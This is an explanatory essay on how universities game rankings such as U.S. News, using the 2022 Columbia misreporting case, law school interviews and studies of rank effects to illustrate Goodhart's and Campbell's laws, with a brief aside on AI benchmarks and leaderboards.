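# How universities game rankings, and what the case shows about AI metrics under Goodhart's law

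## How university rankings are built and what Goodhart's law says

A university ranking orders institutions by a single score so that applicants can compare them easily. The best-known American ranking is Best Colleges, published by U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine. Its first list, in the 1980s, relied only on college presidents' ratings of one another's schools, according to UVA Magazine's *College Rankings and UVA*. U.S. News later added figures on graduation, teaching staff, money and students, and universities learned which figures moved them up. Some sent in wrong numbers, while others rearranged classes, budgets or admissions to suit what U.S. News counted. Their behaviour has become a standard illustration of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles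 Goodhart.

### The 2022 formula

U.S. News kept the previous year's indicators and weights for its 2022 edition, released in September 2021, according to its own summary in WTOP's *Key changes in how 2022 best colleges rankings were calculated* (2021). To rank universities, it converts each university's figures to a common scale, multiplies each figure by a fixed weight, and adds the results to get a score. The weights sum to 100%. It then sorts the universities by score. Two universities with the same figures get the same score, even if they obtained those figures in different ways.

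The Columbia mathematician Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, describes two kinds of input. A survey of presidents, provosts and admissions deans at other universities supplies 20% of the score. The other 80% comes from numerical data that each institution collects about itself. *The Latest College Rankings*, a comparison of four league tables, gives the full breakdown:

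| What U.S. News measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention | 35% |
| Survey of other universities' leaders | 20% |
| Financial resources (spending per student) | 10% |
| Class size | 8% |
| Faculty pay | 7% |
| Student debt | 5% |
| Entrance test scores (SAT and ACT) | 5% |
| Faculty with a terminal degree (the highest in their field, usually a doctorate) | 3% |
| Alumni giving | 3% |
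| Entrants' standing in their high school class | 2% |
| Share of faculty who work full-time | 1% |
| Student-faculty ratio | 1% |

Of the 35% at the top, 17.6% comes from the six-year graduation rate and 4.4% from the share of first-year students who return. Another 8% depends on how the graduation rate compares with the one U.S. News predicted for that university, and 5% on how students with Pell grants, a federal subsidy for poorer students, fare. U.S. News had added the student-debt measures a year earlier, in the 2021 edition.

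Every line of the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. People value a low student-faculty ratio, for example, because it usually comes with more attention from teachers.

U.S. News gets its numerical data in three ways. Universities must report some of it to the federal government, they publish some voluntarily, and they send some directly to U.S. News. Much of the voluntary data follows the Common Data Set, a standard form with counting rules that most leading American universities complete and post online. Thaddeus calls the vetting at U.S. News "cursory". Washington Monthly's *Why the U.S. News College Rankings Are Subject to Cheating* (2022) adds that U.S. News could hardly check some figures even if it tried, because the government does not collect them. According to the article, a false number comes to light only when it looks implausible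 enough for someone to investigate, or when an insider talks. Washington Monthly has an interest in making this criticism because it publishes a competing ranking, but it is clear from the formula that universities supply figures they benefit from making high.

The survey also has problems. UVA Magazine puts its response rate at about 34% in 2021. Washington Monthly reports that some university leaders have long rated their own school high and everyone else's low. Thaddeus repeats the writer Malcolm Gladwell's concern that administrators who know little about a distant university may fall back on last year's ranking. If they do, the old rank partly determines the survey result, which makes up a fifth of the new score.

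### A proxy that fails with no false figure

Class size is a proxy that can mislead even when every number is correct. U.S. News sorts undergraduate classes into five bands: under 20 students, 20 to 29, 30 to 39, 40 to 49, and 50 or more. It takes a weighted average of the percentages of classes in each band, with more weight on the smaller bands. It does not disclose the weights, perhaps to discourage gaming, and it publishes only the percentages for the smallest and largest bands.

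Thaddeus imagines a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It can truthfully report that 90% of its classes have under 20 students, a share that no university in the top 100 claimed in the 2022 edition. But the classes of 500 account for 5,000 of its 5,450 enrolments, or about 92%.

The percentage describes classes, but an applicant wants to know about students. Thaddeus proposes a better measure, which is to sort all enrolments by class size and take the class size at the midpoint. For the imaginary university, this gives 500, compared with a median of 5 when taken over classes. U.S. News has since dropped class size from the formula, along with terminal degrees and alumni giving (Wake Forest University, 2023).

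### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart coined the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to target the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the original formulation, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart also describes the remark as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is an informal saying, like Murphy's law, and cannot be used to predict whether a given measure will fail or how fast.

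The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that Strathern was writing about examination performance. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and also stronger, since Goodhart said only that a regularity tends to collapse.

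The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, possibly before Goodhart. His law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes ...". One of Campbell's cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

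Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes Campbell from Goodhart by what each studied. Campbell studied participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system fail once the rules change, which can happen even if nobody is dishonest. Applied to rankings, their laws predict different harms, and either could occur without the other. Goodhart's law predicts that the table will become less informative to applicants. The second half of Campbell's law predicts damage to the universities themselves, for example when a department passes over the better teacher because the other candidate has a doctorate.

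### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. They call the goal G and its proxy metric M, and imagine someone who cannot see G and so keeps only the cases where M exceeds a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise alone. If M = G + random error, the cases with the highest M will tend to have both high G and lucky errors, so G will predictably fall short of M. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, a university 10 points above average on the metric can be expected to be only 5 points above average in quality. Enrolments and salaries vary from year to year, so a university that tops the list on such a figure has probably had a good year. WTOP reported that U.S. News moved class size, faculty salaries and student debt to two-year averages for the 2022 edition to reduce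 this volatility. Averaging shrinks the error, but any imperfect metric retains some.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. That relationship may have been an approximation that held only for ordinary values, or a different process may take over past some point. Across most universities, a higher share of faculty with doctorates probably goes with better teaching and research. Near 100%, the few faculty without doctorates are no longer a sign of weakness. At Columbia they included language lecturers, artists and the novelist Orhan Pamuk, a Nobel laureate without a terminal degree. Thaddeus remarks that the university would be a lesser place without them.

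*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a correlation as though it were a cause. In Manheim's classroom example, students who sit at the front tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students forward will probably just destroy the pattern. Spending per student works the same way. A rich university may both spend heavily and teach well because it is rich. If a poorer one hires more administrators to raise its spending, its financial-resources figure goes up, since U.S. News counts several kinds of administrative spending, but its teaching doesn't improve, even if its leaders sincerely expected it to.

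*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. U.S. News wants figures that inform applicants, while a university wants to rank high. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In rankings, an example is the university leaders who mark down every rival in the reputation survey.

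The mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. An audit can catch a university that invents its class sizes, but it can't fix regressional error, which occurs even when every figure is honestly reported, or a doctorate count that is no longer very informative at the top of its range. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage depends on how much optimising power people direct at the proxy, which is why they consider the problem especially critical for AI.

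### Four responses to a measure

The variants of Goodhart's law explain why a metric fails. When a ranked university's score rises, the university may have done one of four things.

*False reporting* means giving the ranker a figure that the stated counting rules do not support, whether through carelessness or fraud. In an extreme case, a former dean of Temple University's business school was in prison in 2022 for sending U.S. News false data, according to Washington Monthly.

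*Favourable classification* means using ambiguity in the counting rules to place people, classes or spending where they help the score. Universities with large medical centres must report the cost of treating patients in their federal accounts, but Thaddeus finds that none of the available categories fits well. Yale and Wake Forest appear to report much of it as "academic support", which U.S. News counts towards financial resources. New York University does not include patient care in its spending on instruction, so its score does not benefit in this way. Favourable classification can be hard to tell from false reporting. Johns Hopkins's reported student-faculty ratio went from 10:1 to 7:1 in a single year, which Thaddeus takes as a clear sign that the university had changed whom it counted. The federal instructions allow some discretion over whom to count, but the Common Data Set's allow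 much less.

*Targeting the measure* means changing real behaviour so that the score rises without a matching gain in quality. Baylor University once paid admitted students to retake the SAT. The new scores were genuine, but the students were the same. A university can also cap classes at 19 students, the most that the smallest size band allows. For example, a department with two classes of 25 and one lecture of 200 has no small classes. If it caps the two classes at 19 and moves the 12 displaced students to the lecture, two-thirds of its classes are now small, but the lecture has grown to 212 and the average class size is the same.

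*Real improvement* raises both the score and the quality it stands for, as when a university hires enough teachers to split its lectures into smaller classes. Washington Monthly says colleges can "game" some measures in its ranking, such as the share of work-study jobs that go to community service, only by doing more of what the magazine wants. That is true only to the extent that a measure counts what the magazine wants, which is much easier to achieve for service jobs than for teaching.

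From here on, "gaming" means any of the first three responses, but not the fourth. A single campaign can combine several responses. Clemson University publicly set a goal of reaching the top 20 and, according to *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking*, cut class sizes and changed how it presented teachers' salaries. The salary change looks like favourable classification. The smaller classes could be targeting or real improvement, depending on whether students learned more in them. The U.S. News score does not distinguish between the two, because it rises by the same amount either way.

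An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. Like universities ranked by U.S. News, AI developers know what is measured and benefit from ranking high, so a score may rise because the model has improved or because its developer has gamed the measure.

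## Columbia 2022: checking one university's figures against public records

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988. By the 2022 edition it had risen to 2nd, behind Princeton and tied with Harvard and MIT. No other leading university had climbed as far. Thaddeus wondered why, and in February 2022 he posted an investigation arguing that several of the figures behind the rise were "inaccurate, dubious, or highly misleading".

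Thaddeus checked each number against a second source. He bought a subscription to U.S. News, which shows paying subscribers some of the figures universities report, according to Poets&Quants (2022). He then recalculated the figures under the published counting rules, using Columbia's online class directory, college bulletin, financial statements and federal filings. A Common Data Set would have made this easier, but Columbia was the only Ivy League university that did not publish one. It prepared two for internal use, and an associate provost told Thaddeus that the university did not share them.

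When two records differ, either one of them is wrong or they count different things. Thaddeus had to work through the rules for each measure to tell which.

### Class size

Columbia reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had under 20 students and 8.9% had 50 or more. Chicago had the next-highest share of small classes in the top 100, at 78.9%, and the median for all national universities was 47.9%. Columbia's figures looked odd even before anyone counted classes, because they left only 8.6% of classes with 20 to 49 students. That range includes many lecture courses and most sections of Columbia's Core Curriculum, which are capped at 23.

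In *Spreadsheet on Undergraduate Class Sizes at Columbia*, Thaddeus (2022) listed the classes likely to have enrolled undergraduates. For the comparison with U.S. News, he used fall 2019 and fall 2020, the semesters on which the 2022 edition was based. Following the Common Data Set rules, he left out laboratory and discussion sections, reading courses and classes with a single student. He couldn't apply the rule that a class counts only if at least one undergraduate enrols, because the directory does not show who is enrolled.

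Thaddeus dealt with this by calculating the two extremes. The directory had 3,798 classes at levels that undergraduates normally take and 939 graduate-level classes that they might take. If undergraduates took none of the 939, 62.7% of classes had fewer than 20 students. If they took all of them, the share was 66.9%. Even if they took every small graduate class and avoided every large one, which he considers absurdly improbable, the share would reach only 69.1%. For 82.5% of all 4,737 classes to be small, the directory would need about 740 more small classes.

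The same method gives an estimate of 10.6% to 12.4% for classes of 50 or more. These estimates put Columbia close to Stanford, which reported 68.6% small classes and 12.2% large ones. Uncertainty about graduate classes is therefore much too small to explain the gap between the estimates and the figure Columbia reported.

### Faculty degrees, full-time faculty and the student-faculty ratio

Columbia reported that 100% of its full-time faculty had a terminal degree. Its college bulletin listed 66 full-time faculty whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's, not counting holders of the Master of Fine Arts, which the Common Data Set treats as terminal. (Thaddeus first counted 69, then corrected the number.) Columbia had 1,602 full-time non-medical faculty, so at most (1,602 − 66) ÷ 1,602, or about 96%, had terminal degrees. The share could be lower if some faculty in the professional schools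 also lacked one. Even 96% would have exceeded the 94% that Princeton reported, so the false figure may have gained Columbia little on this measure.

The discrepancy in full-time faculty is larger. U.S. News gives each part-timer one-third the weight of a full-timer:

full-time share = full-time ÷ (full-time + part-time ÷ 3)

Columbia told U.S. News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine. Counting each part-timer as one-third, the full-time share is 1,601 ÷ 1,658.7, or 96.5%. Columbia reported 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time faculty to the government, which gives 1,583 ÷ 2,137, or 74.1%, the lowest share in the top 100. The full-time counts are almost the same, so nearly the whole gap comes from 1,489 part-timers who appear in one report and not the other. U.S. News excludes a few small groups, such as replacements for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus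 doubts that these could account for so many people. He calls the discrepancy "puzzling" and does not claim to have explained it.

Columbia reported a student-faculty ratio of 6 to 1, as it had every year since 2008, but under the rules the ratio was about 11 to 1. The rules exclude students and faculty only if they study or teach "exclusively in stand-alone graduate or professional programs". Columbia's graduate students in engineering and in the arts and sciences belong in the count because their professors also teach undergraduates. Including them gives 13,727 students and 1,207 full-time faculty. Columbia's federal filing for 2008, the only year in which universities had to explain the calculation, shows that it counted only undergraduates.

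Part-time faculty could lower the ratio. If 74.1% of these faculty are full-time, as in the government figures, the total rises to about 1,629 full-time equivalents and the ratio falls to a little over 8:1. So the range of 8:1 to 11:1 reflects uncertainty about part-timers. The figures also constrain one another. Columbia can have a ratio near 8:1 only if it gives up its claim that almost all its faculty are full-time. It could defend the 100% figure for degrees by leaving out language lecturers and arts faculty, but then it would have fewer teachers per student.

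### Instruction spending and patient care

Columbia ranked 9th on financial resources (spending per student) and Princeton 13th, although Princeton had more than eight times Columbia's endowment per student. Columbia's rank was due mainly to the $3.1 billion it reported to the government as spending on instruction in 2019–20, which was more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton reported together. Salaries for Columbia's full-time non-medical faculty came to $289 million, about 9% of the $3.1 billion.

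Thaddeus compared the federal report with Columbia's financial statements for the same year. Both give total spending of $5,037,252,000, but they divide it differently. The financial statements show about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and more than $1.2 billion for patient care. The federal report has no entry for patient care. Because the totals match, that spending must be included under other entries. Instruction is the only entry large enough to hold all of it, since the next largest, research, is $763 million. Thaddeus concludes that much of the patient care spending appears under instruction.

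It is unclear how much patient care spending Columbia counted as instruction. Even if it counted all of it, patient care would make up only about 39% of the $3.1 billion. Some of the gap between the two instruction figures also comes from ordinary accounting differences. The federal format spreads the costs of buildings, depreciation and interest across activities, while Columbia's financial statements list them separately, at about $650 million.

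Columbia may have counted patient care as instruction because medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients. But in 2018–19 its clinical faculty handled about 2.3 million visits and helped to teach 647 medical students. That is more than 3,500 visits per student, so students cannot have attended most of them. The federal category for hospital services did not clearly fit either, because it covers hospitals that a university owns, and Columbia's doctors work in affiliated ones. Whatever the reason, the choice helped Columbia's score, because U.S. News multiplies research spending by the share of students who are undergraduates. At Columbia that share was about one-third, so a dollar of instruction counted about three times as much as a dollar of research.

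### Graduation rates

Columbia's graduation rates were accurate, and anyone can reproduce them from federal data by following the U.S. News method. Three of them (for all students, for students with Pell grants and for students without) counted for 22.6% of the ranking formula. But the method leaves out students who transfer from another institution. In fall 2020, they made up over 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates, the largest share at any private university in its class.

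Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Including the transfers lowers the overall rate to 92% and moves Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. For students with Pell grants, the rate falls from 93% to 83%. One might expect transfer students to finish sooner because they arrive with some credit, and at the University of California they do graduate at higher rates than other students.

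Many of Columbia's transfers enrol in its School of General Studies, which does not promise to meet their full financial need, a promise that Columbia College and Columbia Engineering make to their regular entrants. Thaddeus suspects that the ranking encouraged this arrangement, since a university can take tuition from transfer students without their results affecting its score. He admits that cause and effect are "difficult to prove". A university might admit many transfers for other reasons, such as giving them a second chance at a degree.

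### Columbia's response

Columbia initially defended its position, Poets&Quants reported in March 2022. On June 30, a day before the deadline for the next edition, its provost, Mary Boyce, announced that Columbia would not submit data that year. She wrote in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* (2022) that the university was reviewing how it collected and submitted its data. U.S. News withdrew Columbia's rank in July.

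In September, Columbia published two Common Data Sets and admitted errors on two metrics, class size and terminal degrees. The university's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* attributed the errors to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" and acknowledged that some class-size data had not complied with the U.S. News instructions. It did not explain why the university had used those methods. The admission confirmed Thaddeus's findings on measures worth 11% of the formula.

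Days later U.S. News placed Columbia 18th, its lowest position since 1988, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article quoted by TaxProf Blog (2022). The fall of 16 places does not measure how much the wrong figures had helped Columbia, because U.S. News did not simply replace them with correct ones. It used third-party data where it could and otherwise "assigned competitive set values", according to *Columbia Gets Ranked After All*, a post by the consultancy Ivy Link that cites The New York Times. Colin Diver, a former president of Reed College, which boycotted the rankings, said in BestColleges' *Columbia Loses No. 2 Spot in College Ranking. Now What?* that U.S. News had often filled gaps with numbers 15% below the average for a school's peers. If it did something similar here, Columbia fell partly because it had not submitted data.

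In June 2023 Columbia stopped submitting undergraduate data to U.S. News. In its *Announcement From the University Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*, Columbia cited the influence of rankings on applicants and the difficulty of combining three undergraduate schools into one submission. It also promised to keep publishing Common Data Sets, which an outside advisory firm had reviewed. U.S. News still ranked Columbia in the top 100 in November 2026, according to Bennett's *Ben Mitchell reports four New York City schools in Us News* (2026).

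Former students also sued, claiming that the false data had drawn them to Columbia and let it overcharge them. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in March 2024 but allowed some of the students to revise their complaint. Stempel reported for Reuters that Columbia agreed in mid-2025 to pay $9 million in a settlement covering about 22,000 undergraduates who attended between 2016 and 2022. Columbia did not formally admit wrongdoing, though it said it "deeply regrets deficiencies in prior reporting". If every student applied, each would get about $273 after likely legal fees, according to a New York Times report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2025). The settlement needed a judge's approval. Law360's case history for *In re: Columbia College Rankings Action* lists a July 2025 request for approval but no final approval.

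### Which responses the findings fit

| Finding | Weight in the formula | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Class size | 8% | False reporting |
| Terminal degrees | 3% | False reporting |
| Full-time faculty | 1% | Probably false reporting |
| Student-faculty ratio | 1% | False reporting under U.S. News rules, favourable classification under federal ones |
| Instruction spending | Part of the 10% for financial resources | Favourable classification |
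| Graduation rates | 22.6% | Possibly targeting the measure |

The entry for full-time faculty is tentative because nobody has explained why part-time faculty are missing. The student-faculty ratio has two labels because U.S. News follows the Common Data Set rules, which are stricter than the federal ones. The federal rules make the worksheet that includes graduate students optional. Graduation rates belong under targeting only if Columbia changed its admissions or financial aid with the ranking in mind. Otherwise, the rates are a poorly chosen proxy and involve no gaming.

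Thaddeus was not looking for evidence of real improvement, and none of these findings provides any. Non-transfer students did graduate at a very high rate, which Columbia said was part of the reason it moved from 3rd to 2nd. He also had no second source to check another 20% of the formula, including faculty pay and alumni giving.

A second case at Columbia is harder to classify. In April, Thaddeus (2022) followed up with a note on the university's online master's programme in engineering, which U.S. News had ranked first for five years. Columbia reported that 88.7% of the programme's classes had under 10 students, while no other school in the top ten reached 60%. Its directory listed online students in separate sections. One robotics course had 101 students on campus and an online section of 5, but both groups had the same instructor, lectures, assignments and exams. Since nothing about the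 teaching changed, this was not targeting the measure. At best, it was favourable classification. The U.S. News survey for another type of online programme tells universities to count everyone registered in a class, and if the engineering survey had the same rule, Columbia's figure was false reporting. Columbia had also claimed an average class size of 5 in 2014, four years before it created the separate sections.

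### Fraud or Goodhart's law?

One could object that the case has little to do with Goodhart's law because Columbia's class-size figure was simply wrong, so U.S. News needed an auditor, not a better theory of proxies. Thaddeus's wording gives this objection some support. He mentions Goodhart's law only in a footnote to a remark that counting doctorates may push universities to hire for credentials over merit, and he treats inaccurate data as a further defect.

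The objection holds for the four measures on which Columbia's figures conflicted with its other records. They made up 13% of the formula, and an auditor with access to Columbia's files could have corrected them. But an auditor couldn't check instruction spending until U.S. News wrote a rule saying which category patient care belongs in. And an auditor would have approved the graduation rates, which carried more weight than the four measures combined.

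Even a corrected figure can mislead. An audit would have lowered the reported share of classes with fewer than 20 students from 82.5% to about 65%, and applicants would still have read that about two-thirds of Columbia's classes were small. Thaddeus prefers the median over enrolments, which counts each class once for every student in it. That median was 38 students in fall 2019 and 43 in each of the next two falls, about twice the 20-student cutoff.

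Fraud can still be an example of Campbell's law, since false reporting is one way to corrupt an indicator. The Columbia case is good evidence that auditing would leave much of the problem in place. It is weaker evidence that pressure from the ranking created the problem, because comparing Columbia's figures with public records can't show whether the ranking caused the errors.

### Intent, and how common the practice is

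All four conflicts favoured Columbia. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, that would happen by chance one time in 16. But the figures use some of the same staff counts, and Thaddeus began with a university whose rise already looked suspicious. Honest errors could also lean in one direction, because administrators will probably check an unflattering number but may leave a flattering one unquestioned for years. So the pattern suggests that the ranking influenced what Columbia reported, but it doesn't show that anyone lied.

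Showing intent requires evidence of what people knew. In 2021 a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, the former dean of Temple University's business school, of wire fraud and conspiracy over false data sent to U.S. News. Wire fraud requires intent to defraud, so prosecutors had to prove more than that the data were false. No court has made a comparable finding about Columbia.

The University of Southern California (USC) falls between the two. It hired the law firm Jones Day, which found that USC's Rossier School of Education had misreported data on doctoral students "from at least 2013 to 2021", according to *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (Farrington, 2026). More than 2,000 former online students allege that USC used the resulting rank to sell them degrees. USC denies that the students were harmed, and a trial is due to begin on December 8, 2026.

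Three scandals cannot show how common misreporting is, because each came to light only after someone looked and found a problem. Thaddeus's comparisons with other universities provide slightly more evidence, but it is mixed. The gap between the full-time shares in U.S. News and in government data was far larger at Columbia than anywhere else in the top 100, which suggests that this error was unusual. But all of the top ten appeared to leave graduate students out of their student-faculty ratios, and the University of Pennsylvania used to state in its federal filings that it did so. Many less prestigious universities counted their graduate students and reported worse ratios as a result.

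## What interviews and statistics show about ranked schools

Columbia's public records could not show whether the ranking had led anyone to report wrong figures. To look for that link, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder asked people at ranked American law schools what they do and why. U.S. News has no serious rival in ranking law schools, and it applies one formula to every accredited school.

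Sauder and Espeland's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on over 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation (*New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*). *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) describes an earlier stage of the work, which included 140 interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff, visits to seven schools, and brief conversations with about 90 prospective students at an admissions fair.

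They also interviewed 35 administrators at business and dental schools, according to a passage by them quoted in *Foucauldian view of law school rankings* (2009). They wanted to know which effects were unique to law schools. Business schools were the more useful comparison because they have five or six influential rankings, each with its own formula. If the trouble came from having a single dominant ranking, business schools should have less of it.

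Like law school administrators, business school administrators reported moving money and gaming the figures, but they said that a small fall in rank mattered less and that they kept more control over their reputation. They mostly described the effects of rankings as mixed, while a large majority of the law school interviewees thought rankings did more harm than good. Business schools are covered by more rankings than law schools, which may explain the difference, but Sauder and Espeland note that business deans may simply be more comfortable with market measures.

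### What law schools changed

The interviews point to three effects. Schools moved money, redefined jobs and copied one another's gaming.

The money went to marketing, which schools hoped would raise their reputation scores, and to scholarships for applicants with high grades and test scores. Admissions officers came under pressure to favor high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, over other strengths. Some of the scholarship money may have brought in better students. But schools were competing for a limited number of high scorers, so a school that enrolled more of them often left fewer for the others.

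Jobs changed most in admissions and career services. Espeland told Quartz, in a remark quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation, that careers offices spend "an enormous amount of money" tracking graduates' employment instead of contacting employers and preparing students for the job market. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland says that candidates for dean had to explain in job interviews what they would do about the ranking or the school's reputation. One administrator told Sauder and Espeland that the university's president would not let the school disregard the rankings.

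In Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), Espeland and Sauder describe how gaming of employment rates spread among law schools. Schools once counted only graduates with jobs in law as employed. Then some noticed that neither U.S. News nor the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, had defined "employed", so they began to count any job, including taxi driving and fast-food work. Their employment rates jumped. Schools that kept the old definition fell in the ranking, and many of them switched too, even when they thought the new figure was less useful. Rates close to 100% became common, even in poor job markets.

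At first this was favourable classification, since no rule forbade it. Some schools went further and hired their own unemployed graduates until the reporting date had passed, or paid law firms to hire them. Those jobs were real, so these schools were targeting the measure.

Espeland (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*, explains that U.S. News counted the grades and test scores of first-year students only. A law school could therefore reject an applicant with a low LSAT score and admit the same person a year later as a transfer from another school, without lowering its own average. Columbia's graduation rate also excluded transfer students. Other schools moved students with lower scores into part-time or night programmes, or timed faculty leave to improve the student-faculty ratio.

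Espeland also asks why schools game the rankings instead of improving. Many administrators considered the measures illegitimate, so they felt little obligation to respect them. The ranking comes out every year, while real changes take longer. A number is also far easier to change than the thing it stands for when the two are only loosely connected. A school's reputation takes years to build, but its staff can fill in the reputation survey together in an afternoon and give low scores to the schools ranked near their own. Espeland expects less gaming where people accept the measure, have time to act on it and get credit for effort as well as results.

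These interviews are good evidence that administrators felt pressure from the ranking and that specific practices existed. They can't show how many schools used each practice or separate the ranking's effects from those of other changes, such as changes in the job market for lawyers. Sauder and Espeland acknowledge that interviews are poorly suited to working out "precisely how much rankings are responsible for particular changes".

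### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

In their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder propose two mechanisms for reactivity, the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them.

The first is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which a ranking helps create the differences it is supposed to measure. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but a trivial difference in their figures puts one at 30th and the other at 35th. More strong applicants choose the first school, so its average LSAT score rises and it places higher in the next ranking. After several years, the first school has stronger students, even though the two schools started out equally good.

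The second is *commensuration*, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trains lawyers for public service is hard to compare with one that prepares students for large firms. U.S. News gives each a score, so anyone can say which is ahead and by how much. This makes comparison quick, but it also puts each school in direct competition with every other. A school can improve and still fall in the ranking because others improved more.

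Under Goodhart's law, the measure becomes less informative. Espeland and Sauder make the wider claim that the schools change as well. In Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland adds that the original theory underplayed how much numbers help produce what they measure. Gaming weakens the link between rank and quality, but a self-fulfilling prophecy can strengthen it, because good students and money follow the rank. A ranking that started out arbitrary could look accurate 20 years later, so a high correlation between rank and student quality would not show that it had been right at the start.

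### How applicants respond to rank

Rankings can be self-fulfilling only if applicants respond to them. Sauder and Lancaster (2006) tested this in *Do Rankings Matter?*, using U.S. News law school rankings from 1993 to 2003. Their fixed-effects model compared each school with itself in other years, which removed the effect of lasting differences between schools, such as age or location. Within the top 50, each one-place rise brought roughly 19 more applications on average, and the share of accepted students who enrolled went up by 0.2%. The schools that top applicants chose also tended to rank higher later, as would happen if rankings were self-fulfilling.

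But a school's rank may rise in the same year that it opens a new building or hires well-known professors, and applicants may be responding to those. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, avoided this problem by using changes that U.S. News made to its undergraduate formula. When the formula changes, a college can move up or down even though nothing about it has changed. They found that a one-place rise increased applications by about 1%.

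U.S. News used to rank only its leading colleges by number and list the others alphabetically, with their data. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) summarizes a study by Luca and Smith, who found that rank had no effect on applications to the alphabetically listed colleges. Readers could have used the data to work out roughly where these colleges stood, but apparently few did. So applicants respond to the printed rank much more than to the information behind it.

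Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect from the layout of the printed guide, where a page break always came after the colleges ranked in the top 50. They used 2,613 observations from 2004 to 2013, each covering one college in one year, and estimated that applications fell by 2% to 6% just past the break. The colleges' overall U.S. News scores showed no such drop. The effect was stronger in the earlier years, when more people used the printed guide.

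Researchers disagree about whether each place in the rankings matters. Reback and Alter found that being in the top 25 was associated with 6% to 10% more applications, but that a college's exact rank did not predict the number, according to *Study*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association. Luca and Smith have the stronger design for showing cause because they used changes in the ranking formula. Either way, a university just below a cutoff has a good reason to find a few extra points.

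These statistical studies show that a higher rank brings applicants, which gives schools a motive to game the rankings, but none of them measured gaming. The interviews show some of what schools did in response. Neither kind of evidence shows whether students at ranked schools learned more or less as a result.

### Old ranks in new reputation scores

Malcolm Gladwell's worry that administrators copy last year's ranking into the reputation survey is also testable. *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Bastedo and Bowman, 2009) opens with Oberlin College, which ranked fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1983, when U.S. News relied on reputation alone. In 1988 U.S. News added numerical measures, and Oberlin dropped out of the top ten. Its reputation among other colleges' leaders then fell towards its new rank, although the college had changed little.

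One study followed the top 25 universities and top 25 liberal arts colleges of 1989 until 2006. Its model predicted each institution's later reputation score from its early rank, its early reputation and its change on four other U.S. News measures, such as selectivity and financial resources. Early rank affected later reputation even after controlling for the other two factors, but early reputation had no comparable effect on later rank. The model controls for quality only imperfectly, because the four measures are themselves proxies that colleges can game.

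A new ranking allowed a cleaner test. The Times Higher Education Supplement, a British weekly, launched a world ranking in 2004, with 40% of the score coming from a survey of academics. Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, analysed 197 universities over its first three years. They expected *anchoring*, the tendency to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little. Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the universities are:

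| Ranking used | Reputation survey predicted | Effect of one standard deviation in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2005 | 0.35 |
| 2004 | 2006 | 0.20 |
| 2005 | 2006 | 0.01 (not significant) |

All three estimates control for the university's earlier reputation score. Anchoring on the first list explains the pattern better than academics catching up with real information in the 2004 ranking, such as citations. If they had been catching up, the 2005 ranking should have changed their opinions too, and it didn't. This result also makes a feedback loop less worrying, because the effect seems to be strongest when a ranking is new and may not build up year after year.

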